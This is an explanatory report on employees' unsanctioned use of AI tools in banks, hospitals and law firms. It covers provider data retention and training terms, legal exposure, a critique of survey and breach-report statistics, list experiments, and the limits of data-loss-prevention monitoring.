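# Unsanctioned employee use of AI tools in banking, healthcare and law

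## What counts as unsanctioned AI use in regulated work

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI for work in ways their employer has not approved. Examples include a bank analyst pasting a client's accounts into a free chatbot and a hospital doctor dictating notes into an app the hospital has never reviewed. In most workplaces this is a matter of company rules, but banks, hospitals and law firms are legally bound to protect other people's confidential information, so the same act can also break the law or a professional code.

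The term "shadow AI" comes from shadow IT, an older name for any technology that employees use without formal approval from their IT department. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe the practice as long-standing and rarely malicious, because people want to get their work done and central IT is slow. Departments were building their own databases on personal computers in the 1980s, and cloud services later let anyone with a payment card use software without installing it. Chatbots removed most of the remaining obstacles, but they also changed the risk. An unapproved spreadsheet could sit on a desktop for years without a client record leaving the building, whereas a chatbot on an outside company's servers can process a record only after someone sends it there.

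An employer that adopts an AI tool normally permits it only for stated uses, through a particular kind of account, and with certain data. Use outside any of those limits is shadow AI, even if the tool is on the employer's list of approved products.

### Four ways to fall outside approval

The clearest case is the use of a tool that the employer has never approved. Suppose a bank's approved tools can't answer a developer's question, so the developer uses a phone to ask a chatbot on its website. Doug Ross, a technology executive at the consultancy Capgemini, describes a very similar scene in *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. The bank has no contract with the chatbot's provider and, because the phone is not on its network, no record of the question.

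Using an approved product can still be unsanctioned if the employee logs in with a personal account, held directly with the provider. For example, an associate at a law firm that pays for ChatGPT Enterprise may also have a private ChatGPT subscription, and can stay signed in to both and switch between them. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, switching does not merge the accounts or move chats between them, and the firm's controls normally cover only the account it manages. A memo drafted in the personal account is therefore outside the firm's contract, settings and logs, although a list of the websites staff visit would show ChatGPT either way. Enterprise customers can turn off account switching.

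Using an approved tool is also unsanctioned when an employee enters data that the approval excludes. A hospital might allow a chatbot for rotas and staff notices on condition that no patient information goes in. A nurse who pastes in a discharge summary to get a plainer version for the family breaks that condition, even when using the approved tool and account. Use can also be unsanctioned because of its purpose, even if the tool and data are allowed. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. One interviewee described staff using approved technology, with data they were entitled to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved".

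In the remaining case, the employee plays the smallest part because AI arrives inside software that the employer approved long ago. For example, a bank's video-call program, cleared years earlier for client meetings, might gain a button after an update that transcribes and summarises the call. When an adviser presses it, the client's words pass through a language model that nobody at the bank has assessed. Managers interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues said that vendors were in effect switching such features on for them, and that their security teams had only a general knowledge of these features. None of those managers worked in a bank, hospital or law firm, and the researchers caution that practice may differ in health and finance. But these sectors buy much of the same office software, so they very likely have the same problem. This is still shadow AI because the employer never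 approved the use, though it would be a stretch to call it employee misconduct.

Some employers have no AI policy. Shadow IT is usually defined as technology used without formal approval, so an employer's silence does not count as permission. Unapproved AI use at these employers is therefore best classed as shadow AI without a policy breach, since there is no AI policy to break. It can become a breach as soon as the employer introduces a policy that prohibits it. At one of the Australian operators, staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and they kept using it.

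Surveys count different things as unsanctioned AI use, often without making this clear. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, and a 2025 global study in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies. The 78% can include people whose employers had no rule about AI, or even had no objection to its use, while the 44% should include only people who broke a policy.

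### Where a pasted record goes

A private banker might paste a client's name, holdings and divorce settlement into a chatbot and ask for a one-page summary. The answer may be the same whether the banker uses a personal account or an enterprise account, which is a login under the employer's own contract, but what happens to the record differs. The terms below are those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as of late 2026 unless an earlier date is given.

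The first copy is on the device. The text leaves it over an encrypted connection, so an ordinary network log shows a visit to the provider but none of the record. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data leaving managed devices or networks and warns, blocks or records when the data matches a rule. It may catch the paste on the bank's laptop, but it will not catch one on the banker's own phone. The bank can check an enterprise account afterwards, but it has to ask the banker about a personal one. OpenAI tells users of managed accounts that an administrator may be able to read, export and audit their prompts, files and answers.

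OpenAI stores consumer content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. Eligible business customers can choose one of ten storage regions, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The legal relationship also depends on the account. When an employer opens a Claude for Work account, Anthropic treats the employer as the "controller" of what its staff submit and itself as a "processor" acting on the employer's instructions. The employer gives no such instructions for an employee's private login, because it is not a party to that agreement. If the banker has connected other apps to the account, the companies that run them may also receive some of the data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company spelled this out in its consumer privacy policy in July 2026.

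In a personal account, the banker mostly controls how long the record stays. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat remains until the user deletes it and is then permanently deleted within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Deleting the chat does not delete a file that ChatGPT has saved separately, which someone trying to undo a mistake could easily miss. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, its consumer retention period after deletion is also 30 days. This rises to as much as five years, in de-identified form, if the user allows training, and to two years if automated systems flag the chat as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy.

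Enterprise terms are close to this. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30 days after deletion and the same two years for flagged chats. The larger difference is in who decides, since administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise set the retention period for the whole workspace. Some organisations also negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since 9 June 2026 the company has required 30 days' retention for its most capable class of models on every platform, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. A hospital that approved Claude because of zero retention would have had to review its approval before using those models.

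People at the provider may read the record. OpenAI lists four reasons for which authorised staff or contractors can open consumer content: investigating abuse or a security incident, answering a support request, handling legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed. Anthropic removes the user's ID from consumer chats before any review for training, which protects the banker who holds the account more than a client named in the text. For the text itself, Anthropic relies on tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* advises care with bank details, health records and confidential business documents, which make up much of what these three sectors handle. People can also review some business customers' conversations.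 Under the June 2026 rule for its strongest models, Anthropic bars its staff from reading retained conversations by default, but allows a small group of approved reviewers to do so in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm, and logs each access.

Personal and business accounts differ most in how their data is used for training. On a personal ChatGPT plan, free or paid, data sharing for training is on by default, and switching it off affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic moved in the same direction in 2025. It presented the change to users as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training at Anthropic but does not remove it from models already trained on it. Neither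 company trains on business customers' data by default, but a customer's administrator can opt the organisation in at OpenAI. Anthropic reserves the right to train on commercial chats that a user reports through the feedback buttons, according to *Is my data used for model training?*, so a single thumbs-down from an employee may be enough.

A court may also want the logs, even in a case that has nothing to do with the client. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 a court ordered the company to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and the API (the interface through which other software calls the models), except under zero retention. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu. Team was a plan for businesses, so the order could cover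 a small firm that had paid for a business product. The general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025. The plaintiffs also obtained an order for a random sample of 20 million conversations, which excluded all the business plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that a district judge upheld the order for the sample. In March 2026 a magistrate judge added another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

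Investigators can sometimes obtain chat records without going to the AI provider. In *United States v. Heppner*, a securities-fraud case, the FBI searched the defendant's home and found about 31 documents recording his chats with Claude, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Records from an enterprise account are also within a court's reach, since an opponent can demand from the employer any logs the employer can read. But the employer will at least know about the demand and can contest it.

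### Why it is more than a breach of company policy

In finance, the main duties are to secure customers' data and to keep records. US law requires financial institutions to protect customers' non-public information and to oversee the outside companies that handle it, and a bank cannot oversee an AI provider it does not know its employees are using. Securities firms must also archive their business communications, and regulators have fined them heavily for business messages sent on services they do not archive, such as personal messaging apps ("off-channel communications"). Work chats with an AI tool in a personal account also go unarchived. Whether the firm had to keep the prompt as a record depends on the rule and on how the employee used the answer.

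In health care, whether staff may use an AI tool with patient information depends on a contract. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a provider to sign a business associate agreement with an outside company before that company handles patient information on its behalf. OpenAI offers one to customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare and to healthcare customers of its API. A nurse's personal account has no such agreement, whatever its privacy settings, and a hospital's enterprise account is covered only if the hospital has signed one.

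Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and must supervise the people who work under them, so a partner also bears responsibility when a paralegal pastes client information into an unapproved AI tool. The client can also lose legal professional privilege, which keeps lawyer-client communications out of evidence only if they stay confidential. The judge in *Heppner* relied partly on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy in holding that the defendant's chats were not privileged. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) concludes that typing privileged material into a consumer chatbot risks waiving the privilege, and notes that the opinion leaves open the use of a secure enterprise tool at a lawyer's direction. The law is not settled. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* reports that a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a litigant's use of a consumer AI tool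 did not waive the separate protection for material prepared for litigation.

### Breach, disclosure and harm

A policy breach, a disclosure and a harm can each happen without the others. A banker who asks a personal chatbot how to write a spreadsheet formula may breach policy without disclosing anything. An adviser who presses a new summary button may disclose a client's affairs even if no policy forbids it. Harm means that somebody is worse off, for example because a thief uses a client's data, an employer learns of a patient's diagnosis, or a litigant loses privilege. Most disclosures to a chatbot provider probably cause no such harm, though in these sectors the disclosure alone can be unlawful.

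The Australian interviews show how much the counts can differ. One organisation's DLP software triggered more than 1,300 alerts in a month. An alert means that a rule matched, which may not even be a policy breach, so reporting the 1,300 alerts as 1,300 leaks would be badly wrong. At another organisation, staff committed a privacy breach by putting code containing personal information into an AI tool. The managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed reported no catastrophic consequences, and several called the incidents benign. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because the managers were judging their own organisations and people whose data has leaked often find out late or never.

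Canale and Soulis are careful writers, but they describe one finding from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches in two different ways. In their introduction, they write that one in five of the breached organisations IBM studied reported a breach "involving" shadow AI. A few pages later, they write that one in five organisations suffered a breach "due to" it. The second version omits that IBM counted only organisations that had already been breached, and it presents shadow AI as the cause of the breach rather than as something involved in it.

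## What employees report in surveys

Most estimates of how common shadow AI is come from employee surveys, and they vary widely. In surveys of health and legal staff from 2025 and 2026, the share who reported using tools their employer hadn't approved ranges from about 15% to 59%, and some widely quoted figures for AI use at work exceed 80%. Much of the variation comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question. Sponsorship also matters, because companies that sell approved tools paid for most of the surveys with direct questions about unapproved ones.

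### All sectors together

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers every kind of work. Researchers at the University of Melbourne questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the researchers ran it independently. They recruited people from online panels and matched each country's sample to its adult population by age, gender and region. They call the 32,352 people who had jobs employees, although 7% of this group owned a business with staff and 16% worked for themselves.

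Among employees who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that contravene their organisation's policies or guidelines. Canale and Soulis cite this figure for employees in general, but it excludes the 27% who never use AI at work. If everyone else answered the question, the 44% is about 32% of all employees. The 44% includes 13% who chose "rarely" and 31% who chose "sometimes" or something more frequent.

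In the same set of questions, 48% of employees who use AI said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used AI in their work. Both figures are widely cited. The 61% is a poor measure of shadow AI, because people also hide use that their employer permits, for instance to pass off a report as unaided work. The 48% is a better measure, though not every upload breaks a rule. Gillespie and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, since people like to present themselves well even in an anonymous survey. Their fieldwork is also nearly two years old, and workplace AI use may have changed since then.

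### Hospitals and general practice

The best-known figures for health come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher and software company that sells AI tools to clinicians. CITE Research surveyed 518 US health professionals (256 care providers and 262 administrators) online for the company in December 2025. According to the company's infographic, 17% had used an unauthorised AI tool, which the company rounded up to "nearly 20%" in its press release. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 15% of providers and 19% of administrators had used one.

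If 17% of a random sample of 518 people say yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83/518), or about 3 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 14% and 20%. But this calculation assumes that every hospital employee had the same chance of being in the sample. People who join online panels choose to take part, and they may well be keener on new software than their colleagues. The size and direction of any resulting bias in the 17% figure can't be calculated.

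Far more people had come across unauthorised tools than had used them. According to the press release, 40% had "encountered" one in their organisation, while 41% in the Wolters Kluwer infographic were aware of colleagues using them. These measures differ slightly, and neither is the share of staff who use such tools, because ten colleagues may all know about the same doctor using one.

Fierce Healthcare's headline figure of 57% is the sum of the 40% of respondents who had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work and the 17% who had used one. The sum is correct only if the groups don't overlap, as would be the case if the questionnaire allowed only one answer. Otherwise, it may count some people twice, because anyone who has used a tool has also encountered one. If all the users were among the 40%, the combined share would be 40%. Wolters Kluwer describes its data as "on file", so outsiders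 cannot check, and the safest reading is that the share is between 40% and 57%.

The survey's most alarming result, that one in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care, has a similar problem. Fierce Healthcare reports this as a tenth of all respondents, or about 52 people. But only about 38 of the 256 providers (15%) said they had used an unauthorised tool at all, so at least a dozen administrators would have to have counted their own use as patient care. If the figure covers only providers, it is about 26 people.

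Academic surveys of doctors mostly ask about AI use in general, and some also ask about the employer's position. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,005 UK general practitioners (GPs) in January 2025 through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. A quarter had at some time deliberately used generative AI in their clinical work, up from 20% a year earlier, and most of these had used ChatGPT. Not all of this use can be counted as shadow AI, because only 3% of the GPs reported that their employer had prohibited generative AI, while 11% reported encouragement. In addition, 44% of the sample were partners or principals, who typically run the practice and can approve a tool themselves.

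A later survey of GPs is more relevant to unsanctioned use because it asked where their AI tools came from. The polling firm Savanta conducted it for the Royal College of General Practitioners in July and August 2025 and weighted the answers from England by region, gender and age, according to the RCGP's *GP Voice Survey 2025 Findings Report* (2025). Of the 2,108 GPs covered in Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 28% used AI tools in clinical practice: 13% used only tools provided by their practice, 11% used only tools they had obtained independently, and 4% used both. In total, 15% of GPs therefore used at least one tool they had obtained independently. Some will have cleared it with their practice, but the 15% also excludes GPs who used only practice-provided tools and put patient data into them without permission.

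Hospital surveys tend to be small but have better response rates. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) emailed all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after inpatients) at a large US teaching hospital in August 2025, and 54 replied. Two-thirds of them (36) used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had endorsed no tool for it. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 53% to 78%. Of the users, 28 relied mainly on OpenEvidence, a free service for US clinicians that draws its answers from medical journals, and only four on ChatGPT. Using OpenEvidence is a fairly mild form of shadow AI, because a doctor can look up the side effects of a rare drug there without disclosing anything about the patient.

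*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports more troubling findings from a Romanian hospital, even though the headline figure is lower. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists surveyed between January and March 2026, 44% had used generative AI at least weekly over the previous three months to write or edit clinical documents. Nearly nine in ten of these regular users worked with ChatGPT, mostly on referral and discharge letters. Unless staff first remove the patient's details from such a letter, they are sending part of a medical record to an outside company.

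Few surveys ask what people typed into AI tools. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* did, but it covers students, not employees. Of 204 students who used generative AI, 48 (23.5%) reported entering a patient's name, address or other identifier at least once, including 11 who thought they might have done so by accident. About twice as many reported entering real medical data, anonymised or not.

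*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) addresses unapproved use more directly than the studies above, but gives no rate for it. Its analysis of free-text answers from 357 doctors, collected between December 2023 and January 2024, found that their unapproved use mostly involved ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices. Only doctors who already used AI could take part, so the study cannot show how common unapproved use was among Swedish doctors.

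### Law firms

Of the three sectors, law has the highest figure in surveys that ask directly about unapproved tools. Access Legal, which sells software to law firms, hired the research company Censuswide to survey 200 UK legal professionals in April 2026. According to Legal Support Network's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling*, 59% of fee earners (solicitors, legal executives and paralegals) admitted using unapproved AI applications, such as the free version of ChatGPT, for client work.

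The 59% probably comes from only 100 of the 200 people surveyed, because the sample was split evenly between firm leaders and practitioners, and Access Legal contrasts the fee earners' answers with the leaders'. The sampling error would then be nearly 10 points either way, rather than about 7 for the full 200, and the true share could be from 49% to 69% before any bias from the way Censuswide found its respondents. The percentages Access Legal reports by job, 71% for paralegals and 57% for solicitors, are even less reliable. Ten out of 14 paralegals and 49 out of 86 solicitors would produce these percentages and the overall 59%. The sample presumably included some legal executives too, so the real numbers will differ, but the paralegals' 71% may be based on about a dozen people.

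Access Legal also found that 68% of the firm leaders claimed full visibility of AI use at their firm and saw "zero risk" of unapproved use. The company concludes that many leaders do not know what their staff are doing. That may be right, but unless the leaders and practitioners came from the same firms, some of the confident leaders could run firms with little unapproved use. Censuswide also conducted the survey weeks after a UK tribunal had warned lawyers about putting client material into public AI tools, which could have made people more aware of their own unapproved use or less willing to admit it.

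Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure from a much larger sample. Of 1,816 professionals surveyed in 62 countries in March and April 2026, 34% used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. The share was 41% among those who thought their organisation was moving too slowly on AI. The sampling error on the 34% is only about 2 points, but the figure is not specific to lawyers, since the sample also included people in tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade. People who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely both to find their employer slow and to try tools of their own, so the 41% does not show that slow employers cause shadow AI. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells the AI product CoCounsel to these professions.

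Artificial Lawyer's *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* questions whether the finding applies to the biggest firms. Its writer doubts that many associates or in-house lawyers at major organisations use shadow AI for client work, because being caught would in effect cost them their jobs. That argument is reasonable, but the same risk gives associates who do use it a good reason not to tell a journalist.

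Another widely reported survey is easy to misread as a measure of unapproved use. 8am, a legal technology company, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. LawNext reports that 69% used generative AI for work, but only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose AI tools. If both percentages describe the same respondents, then at least 23% (69 minus 46) and at most 54% of them used AI at a firm that had not adopted it. That does not mean they used it without permission. Of the respondents, 45% were solo practitioners, who have nobody to ask, and 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans to create one.

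### Finance

No public survey of bank employees appears to both ask about unapproved AI use and disclose who answered and how the researchers found them. Some of the accountants, compliance staff and risk staff in the Thomson Reuters sample may work for banks, but the published results do not separate out bank employees.

The best available substitute is the industry comparison by Gillespie and colleagues. Finance and insurance was among the three sectors with the highest use of AI at work (72% to 85%), while health care and social assistance was among the lowest (43% to 47%). Once the researchers accounted for how often people use AI, they found no difference between industries in inappropriate or complacent use. So a bank employee and a hospital employee who use AI equally often seem about equally likely to misuse it, but the bank employee is more likely to use it at all. The share of all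 staff who break AI policy is therefore probably higher in finance than the 32% or so for the workforce as a whole. This inference is rough because the study did not draw a representative sample of each industry, and it combines banks with insurers across 47 countries. The researchers advise treating the comparison as a guide to broad trends.

### Why the estimates differ

The percentages above 80% do not measure shadow AI. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 used AI professionally. That figure includes doctors who dictate notes into a product their hospital bought for that purpose. The table orders the main results by size.

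| Source | Who answered | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Trust | 2,108 UK GPs, 2025 | Currently use an AI tool they obtained themselves | 15% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US health staff, 2025 | Have used an unauthorised AI tool | 17% |
| Blease and colleagues | 1,005 UK GPs, 2025 | Have ever used generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals, 2026 | Use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% |
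| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Have ever used AI against policy | 44% |
| Stoiacovici and colleagues | 126 Romanian hospital staff, 2026 | Use generative AI weekly for clinical documents | 44% |
| Legal Support Network, on Access Legal | UK fee earners, probably about 100, 2026 | Have used unapproved AI for client work | 59% |
| Bagla and colleagues | 54 US hospital clinicians, 2025 | Use AI in clinical work without hospital endorsement | 67% |
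| LawNext, on 8am | Over 1,300 legal professionals, 2025 | Use generative AI for work | 69% |
| Fierce Healthcare, on the AMA | Nearly 1,700 US physicians, 2026 | Use any AI professionally | 81% |

Question wording alone can greatly change the share of respondents who report using AI. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* covers 25 cancer doctors in Luxembourg in 2026. All 25 had used a language model for some purpose, 13 (52%) had used one for non-clinical work, and five (20%) had used one to support clinical decisions.

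Survey results also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. A GP who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts towards Blease and colleagues' 25%, whereas the Romanian researchers counted anyone who used AI less than weekly as a non-user. Asking staff at the Romanian hospital whether they had ever used AI would have produced a figure of at least 44%. The date of the survey also affects the results, because use has grown quickly. In 8am's previous annual report, 31% of legal professionals used generative AI for work, less than half the latest figure.

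People can only report unapproved use if they know what their employer has approved. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 56% of employees who use AI had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 29% of providers and 17% of administrators were aware of their organisation's main AI policies. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence at a hospital that has never mentioned it would answer yes to "do you use AI in your clinical work?", like the 67% in Bagla and colleagues' study, but might honestly answer no if asked about "unauthorised" tools. This probably accounts for a good part of the gap between that 67% and the 15% of providers in the Wolters Kluwer survey, although the one teaching hospital in Bagla and colleagues' study may also differ from the rest of the country.

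People consistently report more AI use by others than by themselves. Blease and colleagues cite a November 2023 survey of 938 UK public sector professionals, in which 45% knew of colleagues who used generative AI and 22% used it themselves. The Wolters Kluwer figures of 41% and 17% are similar. Some of the difference arises because several people can know about the same user, but some may come from reluctance to admit one's own use.

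For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of their peers. The students reported use of about 60% for themselves and almost 90% for others, according to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. He and his co-authors suspect that students are embarrassed to admit their own use. KQED, a US public broadcaster, points out that the students might also be overestimating their peers' use, or both. The gap therefore does not show that the true figure is 90%. Staff at a bank or hospital may also behave differently from students, and they risk more by admitting they use AI because they can lose their jobs over it.

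In a survey of 180 language-model users reported in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 (62%) said they had concealed their AI use from people around them. The most secretive users presumably don't admit this even in a survey. Fear of admitting it lowers the estimates, while online panels full of technology enthusiasts may raise them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Device and network records can provide a separate check, at least on equipment the employer controls.

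### How a list experiment could measure hidden use

Researchers can use a list experiment to ask sensitive questions without learning any individual's answer. They randomly divide people into two groups and show each group a list of statements. People report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

A hospital might randomly split its staff into two groups and ask each person only how many statements on a list were true of them in the past month. The first group would see four ordinary statements: that they worked an extra hour unpaid, took an online course, swapped a shift and ate lunch at their desk. The second group would see the same four plus a fifth, that they put work information into an AI tool the hospital had not approved. A nurse who answers "three" does not reveal which three. Suppose the average is 2.10 in the first group and 2.45 in the second. Random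 assignment makes the groups alike on the four ordinary statements, apart from sampling error, so the extra 0.35 must come from the fifth, and the hospital would estimate that 35% of staff had used an unapproved tool. If only 17% of the first group said yes when also asked directly, the 18-point difference would estimate the share of staff who hide their use.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to AI models instead of people, states that it works only if adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others and everyone reports the total truthfully. A nurse for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals the secret, so researchers choose ordinary statements that are unlikely all to be true of the same person. The method can still cause problems. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on how people misreport sensitive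 matters, warns that common remedies for misreporting sometimes confuse respondents or make the topic seem more sensitive.

List experiments also need far more people than direct questions do, because everyone's answers to the ordinary statements add noise. If the totals have a standard deviation of about 1 and each group has n people, the 95% margin on the difference between the group averages is roughly 1.96 × √(2/n). Splitting the 518 people in the Wolters Kluwer survey into two groups of 259 would give a margin of 17 points. An estimate of 35% would then have a range of 18% to 52%, with the low end just above the 17% who admitted use directly. Matching the direct question's 3-point margin would take about 15,000 people, more than most single employers could recruit.

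*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment to study cheating with AI chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on employees' use of unapproved AI, although Gillespie and colleagues' sample of 32,352 employees would have been more than large enough for one.

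## What network monitoring and breach studies record

Employers can also measure AI use with software on the devices and networks they control, without relying on what staff admit. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 45% of employees used AI regularly on company devices, three times the share a year earlier. IBM (2026) studied organisations that had already lost data, and 43% of them reported an incident involving shadow AI. Both figures are widely quoted, and news coverage has misreported them. The 45% includes approved use, and the 43% is not the share of breaches that shadow AI caused.

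### How a visit becomes a count

A bank can monitor AI use by adding an extension to the browser on every staff laptop. When an analyst opens ChatGPT, the extension records the site, the time and often the login email address, which shows whether the account is the bank's or the analyst's own. Some extensions also read what the analyst types or pastes before the browser encrypts it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can then compare the text with the bank's rules, such as one that looks for account numbers, and log each match as an event, whether or not it blocks the paste.

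A published figure may count people who visited an AI site, conversations on personal accounts, or events that matched a rule. None of these is exactly a count of shadow AI. Monitoring software can distinguish approved tools from unapproved ones only if someone at the bank has given it a list, and approval for a particular purpose is hard to write as a rule.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software misses much of what people type into chatbots. According to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*, most DLP looks for exact copies of known documents, listed words, or regular patterns such as card numbers. That works well for a client list attached to an email. But an adviser might tell a chatbot that the owner of the largest car dealership in a named town is about to divorce and wants to move money first. Anyone local could identify the client, yet the message contains no account number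 and copies no document. Screenshots and information revealed gradually over a long conversation are also difficult to detect. Akamai has a reason to stress these problems because it sells security software that it presents as a solution, but they do follow from how pattern matching works.

Rules also match harmless text, since an invented card number in a developer's test file looks like a real one. The number of logged events depends on how many rules there are. A hospital that adds a rule for patient numbers will log more events even if employees' behavior stays the same.

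### Verizon's 45% and 67%

Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services, compiles its report using data from almost a hundred organisations. These include Akamai, Zscaler and LayerX, which all sell software for controlling what staff do online. Keep Aware, a browser-security company, supplied browser records, according to Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*.

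Verizon counts someone as a regular user if they access an AI platform from a company device at least once every 15 days. This would include a solicitor who uses the firm's own licensed chatbot that often. The report's summary describes the 45% as regular users of AI "(authorized or not)", so the rise from 15% includes employees who started using AI because their employer bought a product during the year and told them to use it.

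Many retellings omit those three words. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* describes the change as a tripling in the use of "unapproved shadow AI tools", and Verdict likewise says the share of employees using shadow AI jumped from 15% to 45%. LayerX makes the same mistake on its website, even though it is one of Verizon's contributors. The law blog Data Privacy + Security Insider keeps the qualification. The error is easy to make because Verizon put the 45% under a heading about shadow AI, right after a figure that does concern unmanaged accounts.

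Of employees who used AI, 67% reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. IT Brew's *Verizon’s DBIR sees more ‘self-inflicted’ GenAI troubles* (2025) shows that the 72% was a share of the 15% of employees who used AI, or about 11% of all employees. If the new figures fit together in the same way, 67% of the 45% who now use AI is about 30% of all employees, nearly triple the earlier share.

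The 30% is a better estimate of shadow AI than the 45%, but it is still rough. It includes staff whose employer lets them use a free chatbot, and it leaves out rule-breaking on employer accounts, such as a nurse pasting a discharge summary into the hospital's own chatbot account when the rules forbid it. Part of the increase may also come from a change in whose devices Verizon counted. Verizon warns that its contributors change over time, and that data other than its incident and breach records tends to come from fewer sources.

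Verizon's data loss prevention (DLP) dataset covers 4,280,149 events in which insiders triggered a rule without malicious intent. Shadow AI was the third most common type. A separate breakdown covers 858,440 events involving generative AI tools. If those are part of the same 4.28 million, AI accounts for about 20% of the total. Verizon reports that the percentage rose fourfold, which would put the previous year's share at about 5%.

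The 858,440 events could come from far fewer people, because Verizon's contributors have told it over the years that a small group of employees tends to commit a large share of policy violations. Few of the events can be breaches, which Verizon counts only when disclosure of data to an unauthorised party is confirmed. The whole report contains only about 22,000 breaches, from all causes.

Staff submitted source code to AI tools far more often than any other type of data. Images and other structured data came next. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the events, or about 27,000. This ranking is a poor guide to what doctors and lawyers paste, because hospitals and law firms employ few programmers. Code also has a distinctive form, which a detection rule can probably recognise more easily than a paragraph about a patient's symptoms.

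Verizon also found that at the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect the pages a user views so that they can answer questions about them. On a hospital laptop, those pages might include a patient's record, even if the doctor never pastes anything into the extension.

### What security companies see among their customers

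Akamai recently bought LayerX and published data from LayerX's monitoring of its customers. Netskope, which sells software that inspects and controls cloud traffic, publishes a similar report each year. Both companies profit if readers conclude that they need more monitoring. Their headline figures combine all industries, with no separate rates for banks, hospitals or law firms.

In the LayerX data, 47.11% of workplace AI conversations took place under a personal identity. Of the conversations under a corporate email address, 14.4% used a personal subscription instead of the employer's licence. An employee can easily create such an account by signing up for a free chatbot with a work address. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside an enterprise licence (47.11% plus 14.4% of the remaining 52.89%). Users of ChatGPT and Claude can turn training off, though many probably never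 do, so Akamai goes too far when it says the AI provider was training its models on data from the work-address accounts with personal subscriptions.

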